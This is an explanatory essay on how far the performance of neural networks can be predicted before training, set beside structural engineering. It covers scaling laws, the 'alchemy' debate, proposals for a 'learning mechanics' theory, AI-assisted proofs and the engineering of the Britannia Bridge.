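# Predicting whether a machine-learning system will work before building it

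## What it means to predict a learning system before building it

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. They contain adjustable numbers called parameters, which a training procedure changes a little at a time to improve the outputs. Training a large network is expensive, so builders would like to know beforehand how it will perform. They can now predict some properties but not many others, and a few researchers have even compared the field to alchemy. Structural engineers are better able to predict how a design will perform, and a steel beam makes a fair comparison because the whole calculation fits in a few lines.

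Suppose the beam spans 6 metres between two supports and has to carry 20 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of two tonnes, at its centre. Each support pushes up with half the load, 10 kN, at a distance of 3 m from the middle. The bending moment there (force times lever arm) is therefore

$$M = \frac{PL}{4} = \frac{20 \times 6}{4} = 30 \text{ kN·m}$$

The stress this puts on the steel depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section, which engineers summarize with a number they look up in a table, called the section modulus. For a beam with a section modulus of 200 cm³, the greatest stress is 30 kN·m divided by 200 cm³, or 150 megapascals (MPa). A common structural steel starts to deform permanently at 250 MPa, its yield strength, so the margin is 250/150, or about 1.67.

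Is that enough? The University of Michigan's *Bending Stresses in Beams*, a set of lecture slides for architecture students, puts the allowable stress for steel at 0.6 to 0.66 of yield, depending on how closely other members brace the beam. Here that means 150 to 165 MPa, so the beam sits exactly on the stricter limit. Its own weight, which the sum left out, adds about 5 MPa and pushes it over. The engineer chooses a heavier section or adds bracing, and nobody has ordered any steel yet. The slides also list ways to fail that this sum does not cover, such as twisting sideways or sagging too far. Those need separate calculations. (If the beam is 20 cm deep, it sags by about 2 cm.)

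In 2019 Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* contrasted this with the way people build neural networks. The mathematician Boris Hanin told the magazine that builders often make design choices by trial and error, although there are infinitely many possible choices.

### The parts of a training run

A training run can be described precisely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, into four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule. One example is *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a language model from Marin, a project that develops its models in public and lists every ingredient.

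The architecture is the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Marin's model has 33 layers, each 3,328 units wide, and 6,701,811,712 parameters. The data are just under 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, computer code and mathematics.

The task determines the loss, which is the number that training is meant to lower. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers often convert the loss into "perplexity". A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

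The learning rule says how to change the parameters. Marin used an elaborate one, but the basic version is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters and t counts the steps. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew slightly. Subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the move.

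A model with one parameter can show how gradient descent works. Suppose the model's output is θ times its input, the data is a single example with input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step takes θ from 1 to 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64. The second step takes θ to 2.92 and the loss to 0.0256.

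These are values of the training loss, the loss on the example used for training. It goes to zero as θ approaches 3, but that proves little about other inputs. If a new example has input 3 and correct output 10, the fully trained model outputs 9 and its loss is 1. This is a test loss, the loss on data the model was not trained on, and it is usually what the builder cares about.

The builder, rather than training, sets the hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the width, the number of layers and the batch size (how much data goes into each step). Marin's run took 53,131 steps, each with 32 passages of 4,096 tokens. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and fell over the last fifth. The run's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, was 3 × 10²⁰. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 2.8 × 10²⁰, so the builder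 can at least estimate a run's training compute in advance.

The system's performance is harder to predict than its cost. Besides test loss, the usual measure of performance is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems.

### Known equations, unknown outcome

We can calculate how training the one-parameter model will end without running it, much as we can calculate the stress in the beam before building it. Each step multiplies the distance between θ and 3 by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2, so the loss after t steps is 16 × 0.04ᵗ. At a learning rate of 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so θ overshoots by more at every step and the loss grows without limit.

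Suppose the output is now the input times two parameters, which makes the smallest possible two-layer network. The gradient for each parameter contains the other parameter, so how far one moves depends on the other's current value, and there is no longer a single shrinking factor. Marin's model has 6.7 billion parameters and 33 layers of nonlinear operations. Its data is billions of tokens of text instead of the toy model's numbers 2 and 6, and nobody knows how to condense that text into an equation.

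Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. A researcher can record every parameter, gradient and loss value and repeat the experiment at will, which few other sciences allow. The difficulty is that an enormous number of quantities all act on one another, and that no one has found a simple description of the data.

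That seems right, though someone with a complete record may still not know which parts of it matter. Marin's retrospective on a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, describes a first phase of about 70,000 steps in which the loss spiked much more often than it had in a model with 8 billion parameters or in trials with 70 billion. The project was open, so outsiders could look at the curves. Some told the team that the run was doomed, some hedged, and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. They all had the same measurements but no equivalent of the yield strength to compare them with.

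The only exact way to find out what a training run will produce is to carry out every step of it. A useful prediction must take much less computation than the run itself, so it has to skip most of the detail, in the hope that some useful quantities don't depend on it. Simon and colleagues give the example of fluid in a pipe. Solving for the path of a turbulent flow is extremely hard, but whether the flow will be turbulent depends on a single figure, the Reynolds number, which is easy to compute from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. For water moving at 1 metre per second through a 2 cm pipe, it is about 20,000, well into the turbulent range. By the same reasoning, the final loss of a network might be predictable even though the final value of any particular parameter is not.

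### Three grounds for confidence

When a builder says that a system will work, the confidence can rest on quite different things.

It can rest on a first-principles prediction, calculated from a description of the data, the model and the training rule without training the model. The formula 16 × 0.04ᵗ is an example. Such calculations exist for realistic networks only in special cases. Simon and colleagues describe one family of networks that change so little during training that their equations become nearly linear. Theorists can accurately calculate the expected test error of these networks. Unlike practical networks, however, they do not develop new internal representations of their data.

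More often the confidence rests on extrapolation. The builder measures small systems, fits a curve and reads off the value for a large one. The main tool is scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. The toy model shows how extrapolation differs from calculation. Someone who knew nothing of gradients but had seen the losses 16, 0.64 and 0.0256 would notice that each is 4% of the one before, and would correctly forecast 0.001024 for the third step, the same number the formula gives. But the trend would give them no grounds for predicting what happens at a learning rate of 0.3, while the formula shows that training will diverge.

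The remaining way to judge whether a system will work is to test it once it is built. Testing requires no theory or trend, and it catches faults that nobody thought to predict. But it happens after the money to build the system has been spent, and testers must still infer from the inputs they tried how the system will handle the ones users supply.

In practice people combine these. Even the beam calculation uses a yield strength that somebody measured by pulling steel samples apart. It is still a calculation because the measurement is of the material, and no one had to build a series of smaller beams first.

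### Questions to ask of a prediction

Claims to have predicted something about a neural network differ in five ways: what the researchers predicted, what they had to measure first, whether they stated the prediction in advance, how large the error was, and over what range the method holds.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model above is part of the Delphi project, a family of models that Marin trained by a single recipe, with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ operations upward. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to forecast the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than training that model.

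In this case they predicted a loss rather than an ability. The two are related. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article for the AI developer Anthropic, that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But the pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show how well the model will do these things. Benchmark scores can also hide improvement. Marin reports that its models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations score close to chance, even while the probabilities they assign to the right answers improve smoothly. On a multiple-choice question, a model can raise the probability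 of the right answer from 10% to 20% and still get no credit because it gives a wrong answer 40%.

The team had to measure a whole series of trained models. A scaling law applies only to the training recipe it was measured on, whereas a known yield strength applies to every beam of that grade of steel. Simon and colleagues say no existing framework can reliably derive the steepness of the curve from the dataset and the architecture, so a builder who changes the data substantially should expect to measure again.

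Marin registered its forecast before the result was known. This matters because many curves fit a handful of points, and someone who already knows the result can choose one that fits it too. Agreement with a known result is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict, unless the method left nothing to adjust.

According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 existing models. They scored them by absolute relative error, the gap between the predicted and observed loss as a share of the observed loss. By that measure, an error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.000 is a miss of 0.004. Whether a given percentage is impressive depends on how much the loss was going to change anyway. If a larger model lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, a forecaster who guesses "no change"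 is off by only 10%, so an error of 5% would not be impressive. Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses, and no forecast made beforehand can reliably have an error smaller than that spread. Marin trained its larger models from several random starts, which lets anyone check how wide the spread is.

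The beam's clearest remaining advantage is that engineers know the range over which its formula holds. The bending formula assumes that stress stays proportional to stretch and that the beam bends only slightly, so an engineer knows from the theory itself that the formula stops working once the steel yields. Simon and colleagues want any theory of deep learning to be just as explicit about where it breaks down. A fitted curve doesn't show where it will fail. Marin's held across a factor of about 300 in compute, for one architecture, one mixture of mostly English data and one rule for setting the hyperparameters, but the fit can't establish whether it would hold across another factor of 300.

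## The dispute over practice that outruns theory

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that they cannot calculate in advance how a neural network will turn out. Those who think it matters a great deal argue roughly as follows:

1. Builders can't work out most properties of a trained network from its design.
2. People now rely on these systems in medicine and other areas where a surprise can do harm.
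3. Where engineers can predict how a design will perform, as with a steel beam, they can do so because somebody worked out why such designs behave as they do.
4. Researchers could come to understand neural networks in the same way.

Hardly anyone denies that builders mostly have to train a network to find out whether it works. Some researchers conclude that the field should put more of its effort into understanding how networks work. Others think that working technology comes first and theory follows in its own time. Still others think that easy testing makes theory unnecessary, or that these systems are too complex for any theory ever to explain.

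### The alchemy talk

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper that had stood up well. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He thought that was fine for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

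Much of the talk was about gradient descent and how easily it goes wrong. One example came from an engineer named Boris, whose network stopped learning after somebody changed the way the software rounded numbers. Boris was using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that divides each step by the square root of a running average, v, of squared gradients:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta_2 \, v_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

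Here g is the latest gradient and β₂ is normally 0.999. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the gradient dropped out of the formula, v stayed at its starting value of zero, and the software divided by zero. A colleague worked this out after the talk, and Rahimi and Recht conceded in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the example was a software bug and less damning than the others.

Two further cases came from user reports of problems with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. In both, changing the order in which the computer added numbers led gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. Order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In the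 TensorFlow cases, such differences didn't cancel out over a long run, though a builder would hope they would.

The speakers also showed a small two-layer network on which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum. Another colleague objected that the problem's condition number, which measures how unevenly it is scaled, was 10²⁰ and seemed too high to be fair. Rahimi and Recht reran it at 10⁵ and saw similar behavior. Uneven scaling slows gradient descent because the same learning rate applies in every direction. If the loss curves 100,000 times as sharply in one direction as in another, each step small enough for the sharp direction covers only about a hundred-thousandth of the remaining distance in the shallow one.

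Their broader complaint, which seems more important than any of these cases, is that practitioners adjust a model's design until gradient descent can fit it. As a result, an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can give a worse test error on the same model. The builder of a network can't choose the model and the training rule separately, the way a structural engineer can choose the grade of steel and the shape of a beam, and so has little chance of predicting the result from facts about each.

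In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they mainly meant "better empiricism", not more theorems, as many listeners had assumed. They had in mind the way an experimental physicist runs controlled experiments to explain a complex system. They objected that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, but they did not want the field to invent less. Rahimi had also meant to praise batch normalization in the talk, but he panicked on stage and left the line out. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network, and it works extremely well even though nobody could properly explain it.

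### Artifacts before theory

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on neural networks for images, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that the invention has almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

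He also thought that insisting on theory had already harmed the field once. The loss of a neural network is not convex (it need not be shaped like a single bowl), so nobody could guarantee that training would find the lowest loss. By LeCun's account, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, and turned to methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. The methods he scorned included "1957-style random feature methods", presumably a dig at the prize-winning paper, which was about random features.

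This is good evidence against requiring proofs before accepting a method. It is weaker as a complete explanation of the lost decade, since computers were slower and datasets smaller then. It also doesn't address the position of Rahimi and Recht, who had not asked anybody to give up a method that works. LeCun himself advised Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning, so he agreed that there should be more theory.

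Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, wrote that the researcher Moritz Hardt had made the same point as LeCun to him a year earlier, and that a small group had found it hard to make progress. He now called the problem one of pedagogy. LeCun had probably become good at building models by running more experiments than almost anyone, but a newcomer sees whole working models with no explanation of their small parts. Rahimi wanted skilled model builders to supply simple experiments and simple theorems that others could learn from. This is a more modest request than the word "alchemy" suggested, and a field could meet it and still be unable to predict the loss of a new network.

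Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, took up the car-keys analogy in a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He granted that LeCun was right in one sense, because a strict theoretical criterion can hold back useful algorithms. Jack Edmonds had warned of this in the paper that defined polynomial time, the standard measure of whether an algorithm is efficient. But Barak argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find keys, does well to start where the light is and work outward. This is a fair defense of studying toy models, provided that someone eventually extends the work beyond them.

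In 2026 LeCun returned to the limits of theory in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI in science. He said that some collective behavior does not usefully reduce to a few equations, and gave as examples a pile of sand and two sheets of carbon that become a superconductor when twisted 1.1 degrees relative to each other. A learning system can be trained on data to predict such behavior without explaining it. But he also praised the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun wasn't discussing the theory of neural networks, but the same distinction could apply to them. A few equations might predict some properties of a trained network, such as its loss, but not others.

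### Jordan's missing discipline

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made a different complaint in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, a 2018 essay that the Harvard Data Science Review republished in 2019. It begins with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy, when a geneticist pointed out white spots near the heart of the fetus and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. Jordan found that this link came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the spots on the newer machine were only noise. When he told the geneticist, the geneticist replied that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived.

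Someone had applied a statistical result to conditions it didn't cover, and no procedure existed to catch the error. Nothing in this chain had malfunctioned. The study may well have been right about its own machine, and the new machine was better. Jordan concluded that people were building large systems out of data, algorithms and human decisions much as they put up buildings before civil engineering existed. He thought they lacked an engineering discipline with its own principles of analysis and design.

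A better theory of how networks train would be at most one part of the discipline Jordan was asking for. Even a perfect theory of gradient descent would not have helped the geneticist, who needed to know where a number came from and over what range it was valid.

### Progress by benchmark

Another response to Rahimi and Recht is that the habit they criticized is the reason the field advances. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory, grant that much of the last decade's rapid progress came from organizing research around agreed benchmark tasks, and they cite the statistician David Donoho. His *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) attributes the field's speed to shared data, shared code and scored public challenges. Anyone can download the best entry, change one thing and see at once whether the score goes up, without having to know why.

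When thousands of people tune models against the same test, they may end up fitting its quirks. In 2019, Recht and three colleagues checked for this by building a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had been best on the old test were nearly always best on the new one. Hardt has since argued that benchmarks in general are more trustworthy for ranking models than for scoring them.

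This evidence supports using benchmarks to choose between existing systems. It gives much less support for using them to predict how well a system will do, because the scores shifted by more than a tenth even though the new images came from nearly the same source. Iteration also requires a team to be able to afford many attempts. A team can try a hundred variants of a small model, but it usually gets only one attempt at the largest run it can afford.

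### Learning mechanics

By 2026, Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, were arguing that a theory was already emerging, which they call learning mechanics. In physics, mechanics explains how forces move objects. In learning mechanics, the model's parameters take the place of the object, the gradient acts as the force, and training settles at a low point on the loss surface, as a ball does in a valley. The group aims to predict average behavior accurately, whereas older learning theory mostly sought worst-case guarantees.

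They offer five kinds of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. The two-parameter model described earlier is one of these. If both parameters start equal and small, and the learning rate is tiny, then for a suitable choice of units their product p obeys dp/dt = 2p(s − p), where s is the value that fits the data. The product lingers near zero, then climbs quickly to s, and it climbs sooner when s is large. Larger linear networks likewise pick up the strongest patterns in their data first.
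- Networks become simpler to describe as their size goes to infinity, just as the gas law becomes exact for an infinite number of particles and works well for real gases.
- Some measurements follow simple laws that nobody has yet derived. Scaling laws are the main example, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion once had the same status.
- Theorists have learned how some hyperparameters affect training, so that builders can sometimes choose a learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.
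- Different systems turn out alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Researchers have also found that the internal representations of language and vision models grow more similar as the models improve, although the size of this effect depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

The third and fifth items are patterns that still need a theory, more than parts of one. They do show regularities to explain, and it was not obvious in advance that there would be any.

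Simon and colleagues also say the finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" is the most demanding requirement, because every assumption must eventually follow from the description of training alone. By "comprehensive" they mean that the theory should give one picture of training, internal representations and final parameters, but not every detail. "Humble" means stating where the theory stops working.

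No existing work has all seven virtues. Scaling laws are useful and predictive but not fundamental, while exactly solvable networks are fundamental but mostly too simple to help builders. The rule for carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one comes closest, because theorists derived it and builders can use it. But the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain how well the rule works at practical widths.

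Much of the program also depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and smaller boxes bring it closer to the real atmosphere. Greater width and depth would likewise bring a network closer to the infinite one, so a finite network saves money but is typically less accurate. Proponents say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that no other method could provide. That condition is unusually clear, given that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

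They want the theory because it might help explain brains and should spare builders a good deal of trial and error. They also argue, on safety grounds, that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables to watch. Jesse Hoogland made a similar case in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, by comparing AI with steam engines, where preventing disasters required scientific understanding. Hoogland hopes that theory will one day guide the choice of training data well enough to control what a model can do, which is far beyond what anyone can do now.

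### Objections to the program

The most common objection is that able people have looked for such a theory for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. The first answer is the strongest, because the older approaches had a different aim. On LessWrong, a discussion site, LawrenceC titled a post *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. It discusses a 2016 paper showing that networks can fit even random labels, which undermined older explanations of why they succeed on new data. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series on the same site, faults classical learning theory for its assumptions, limits, metrics and aims. Even this harsh critic expects a better theory, and proposes building it on singular learning theory,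 which studies learning through the geometry of the loss surface. Past failure is therefore a poor guide to whether the new attempts will succeed, though none of this shows that they will.

A second complaint is that theorists understand only objects much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that the gap is large. In the near term they hope for "local theories" of single components, and they cite scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, better optimizers and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

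In *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, LawrenceC called the paper by Simon and colleagues closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment. He wrote that it makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. In his view, such theory has so far mainly led to more theory that explains known facts. He named the rules for scaling hyperparameters as the notable exception, but added that experiments or a simple toy model can also yield them. He also said engineers had told him that this kind of academic theory had not helped them with language models.

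Part of this disagreement is about what counts as theory. Scaling laws are the most valuable item on Simon and colleagues' list of local theories, but they are only fitted curves. Without them, theory has few practical successes, and LawrenceC seems closer to the truth about the present. After more reading and discussion, he soon reported being slightly more positive, at least about mean-field theory, which describes the neurons of a very wide network as a population instead of one by one. That work led to the hyperparameter rules, so its one practical success had a longer history than he had realized.

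Other skeptics say that a model's high-level behavior is what matters, and that a theory of parameters and gradients is too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs several levels of study. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, would be the biology, and the study of abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. They concede that learning mechanics is the furthest from the psychology, and illustrate the difficulty by inviting readers to write down a function that tells cats from dogs by their pixels.

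The division is sensible, but LawrenceC points out that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm a particular network has learned. It could therefore achieve its own aims and still not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

The remaining technical objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. A commenter on the review argued that today's theory is impressive, but that its failure to connect with the best language models is a clue that the complexity that matters is probably in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it's unclear how anyone could work that out in a principled way from only the loss functions for the three tasks, without looking inside them.

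LawrenceC answered that the training procedure must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He also asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to succeed where theories of learning had not. Simon and colleagues say that both are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among ten open questions that they expect researchers in learning mechanics to solve within a decade. The commenter's example seems to involve the harder of the two problems, since the data still lack a simple description.

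### Theory by machine

There may be little point in people trying to understand AI if AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. LawrenceC thought this was their weakest response, mostly because he doubted that theory is already useful.

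AI systems can prove theorems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, an August 2026 review, identified 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. The reviewers classed 510 as fully resolved, 329 by proving the conjecture and 181 by disproving it. Combinatorics led by a wide margin, followed by number theory, algebraic geometry and probability.

AI has also had successes in the mathematics of learning. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) concerns the randomized Kaczmarz algorithm, an ancestor of the methods that train neural networks. It is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent that uses a random sample of the data at each step. The algorithm solves a set of linear equations by repeatedly picking one at random and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. Take x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, starting from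 (0, 0). Moving to the nearest point on the first line gives (1.5, 1.5), and moving from there to the nearest point on the second gives (2, 1), which solves both equations. The algorithm needs many more steps when the lines cross at a narrow angle, and the open question was how slow it can be in the worst case.

The researchers first reduced the problem to an elementary inequality containing a constant, and an AI system proved it for a value of the constant close to the best possible. They then asked two public models, Gemini Deep Think 3.1 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, to solve the whole problem on their own.

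*VALG* (2026) describes a system of AI agents built specifically for machine-learning theory. When a proof fails, the system determines whether the fault is in a single derivation, the proof's structure or the theorem's statement, and directs the next attempt accordingly. Its developers tried it on nine subproblems from five open problems posed for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, on topics including differential privacy (a way of protecting individuals' data) and online optimization.

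Progress has also been quick in statistics, a neighboring field. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro took about 90 minutes to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture about a standard method for limiting false discoveries. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had failed after about 20 hours of work with several agents.

A builder cannot use these results to predict what a language model will be like after training. The results also began from precisely stated questions, whereas several of the ten open questions in learning mechanics have no precise statement yet. One is what a theory of natural data would look like. AI may soon overcome this obstacle, because VALG can already revise the statement of a theorem when a proof fails, and experiments on small networks take little enough compute for an agent to run thousands of them.

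So the expectation that human experts will stay central looks like the weakest of the three replies. Still, the objection is about who will find the theory, which presupposes that there is one to find. A builder who wants to know whether a network will work may not care who derived the formula, but someone responsible for overseeing the AI that derived it has more reason to care and would want people to be able to check the derivation.

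## What bridges, propellers and steam engines show

Both sides of the dispute over theory cite the history of engineering, one to argue that prediction depends on explanation and the other that inventions come before explanations. The historical cases don't fully support either side. In the 1840s a few engineers working from an incomplete theory designed an entirely new kind of railway bridge, which carried trains for 120 years. A bridge completed in 1940 lasted only four months, although its respected designer had relied on a well-tested theory.

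### Britannia Bridge

In 1845 Robert Stephenson had to take a railway across the Menai Strait, between the island of Anglesey and mainland Wales. According to Network Rail's *The history of the Britannia Bridge, North Wales*, the Admiralty insisted on 105 feet of headroom and no obstruction to ships even during construction, which ruled out an arch. Stephenson also distrusted suspension bridges for trains, because he had been called in to replace one whose deck rose and fell in waves as trains crossed. He decided to run the trains through a wrought-iron tube, in effect a hollow beam, spanning about 460 feet.

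Robert Stephenson asked William Fairbairn, who had long experience of building in iron, to break model tubes and see how they failed. Fairbairn tried round, oval and rectangular ones. Most of the oval and rectangular tubes failed at the top, where the thin plate wrinkled under compression long before the load was enough to tear the bottom. One tube, about 18 inches deep, failed at 6,812 pounds with its thinner plate on top, but carried 12,188 pounds when Fairbairn turned it upside down.

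Fairbairn needed a way to apply results from small tubes to a large one, so he brought in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson. Hodgkinson already knew how to calculate the stress in a beam loaded at its centre, using the same rule, PL/4, that gives the bending moment in a modern steel beam. *On Britannia Bridge* (2021), an engineer's blog post, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that no structural theory of the time could have served to design the tube. But Hodgkinson didn't know how much stress a thin plate could take before it wrinkled.

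Engineers usually treated the stress at which a material fails as a constant of that material. Hodgkinson tested three tubes that were alike except for the thickness of their plates. The tube with 0.525-inch plates failed at 19.2 British tons per square inch (a British ton is slightly heavier than a metric one), the one with 0.272-inch plates at 14.5 tons, and the one with 0.124-inch plates at 7.7 tons. The failure stress therefore depended on the shape of the structure, and Hodgkinson could find it only by experiment. Clark, the resident engineer, reprints the results in his history of the project, *The Britannia and Conway Tubular Bridges*.

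In February 1846 Stephenson reported that, by Hodgkinson's provisional formula, a full-size tube with one-inch plates could carry 747 tons at its centre, on top of its own weight. He thought this was enough for any real train but left too small a margin, and he wanted better data. Fairbairn therefore built a one-sixth scale model, 75 feet between supports and 4 feet 6 inches deep. The team hung iron from the middle until the model broke, repaired it, strengthened the part that had failed and broke it again.

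| Test | Weight of tube (tons) | Breaking load at centre (tons) | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1846 | 5.1 | 35.5 | Bottom tore |
| July–August 1846 | 5.4 | 43.3 | Sides buckled |
| September 1846 | 5.5 | 56.3 | Bottom tore |
| October 1846 | 5.7 | 66.1 | Bottom tore |
| December 1846 | 6.2 | 68.6 | Bottom tore, 21 feet from the centre |
| April 1847 | 6.3 | 86.1 | Top crushed |

A little over a ton of extra iron more than doubled the tube's strength. Upright stiffeners along the sides, added before the September test, gave the most strength for their weight. They weighed about 90 kilograms and raised the breaking load by 13 tons. In December the tube tore where the extra bottom plates stopped, and Clark concluded that the sudden change in thickness had made the bottom weaker there than if it had been thin throughout.

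In the calculation for the last test, only the breaking load came from experiment, and the rest came from theory or the tube's measured dimensions. Half of the tube's own weight counts as if it hung from the centre, and adding this to the breaking load gives a total of 89.2 tons. The bending moment was therefore 89.2 × 75 / 4, or about 1,670 ton-feet. The top and bottom were about 4.25 feet apart, so each had to resist a force of 1,670 / 4.25, or about 393 tons. The top had 26.5 square inches of iron, so it failed at about 14.8 tons per square inch.

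Clark also gives the rule for enlarging a tube. If every dimension grows by a factor of n, the area of iron and the strength grow by n², but the weight grows by n³. A tube six times the size of the final model would bear 36 × 89.2, or about 3,210 tons at the centre. Its own weight would be 216 × 6.25, or 1,350 tons, which is equivalent to a load of 675 tons at the centre and leaves about 2,540 tons for everything else. The model used less than 4% of its strength to support its own weight, and the enlarged tube would use 21%. At about 28 times the size of the model, a tube would break under its own weight.

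This works only if the large tube fails in the same way as the small one, and the team had drawn the wrong conclusions about that from the early models. The sides of the small tubes had kept their shape so well that nobody expected trouble from them, but they turned out to be the hardest part to get right. In one of the full-size tubes, the ironwork that stiffens the sides weighs 215 tons, more than a third of the sides' total weight. Fears about the top proved groundless. The sequence of tests was also less tidy than a textbook example of extrapolation, because the last and most informative one came too late to have much influence on the design.

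Hodgkinson advised adding suspension chains, but Fairbairn thought the tube could do without them. The theory was too uncertain to settle the question, so Stephenson built the towers tall enough for chains and then left the chains out. In early 1848 his team supported the first full-size tube, made for a smaller bridge at Conway, at its ends and loaded it. According to Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*, Fairbairn wrote that the test bore out what the model had led them to expect. Fairbairn was not a neutral witness, and he soon resigned in a quarrel about credit. But Clark, who was on Stephenson's side of that quarrel, also wrote that the result agreed closely with the calculation.

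So the team predicted the strength of a new kind of structure, though they couldn't fully explain why thin plates wrinkle. To allow for what they didn't know, they used extra iron and built masonry that went unused. The bridge worked, but it was so expensive that few engineers copied it.

### Propellers and the law of similitude

In 1916 aircraft designers had a similar problem. They could make a propeller of almost any shape but could not reliably calculate how hard it would pull. William Durand and Everett Lesley, at Stanford University, tested 125 propellers over ten years to measure this, and aircraft engineers used the data for many years afterwards, according to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*.

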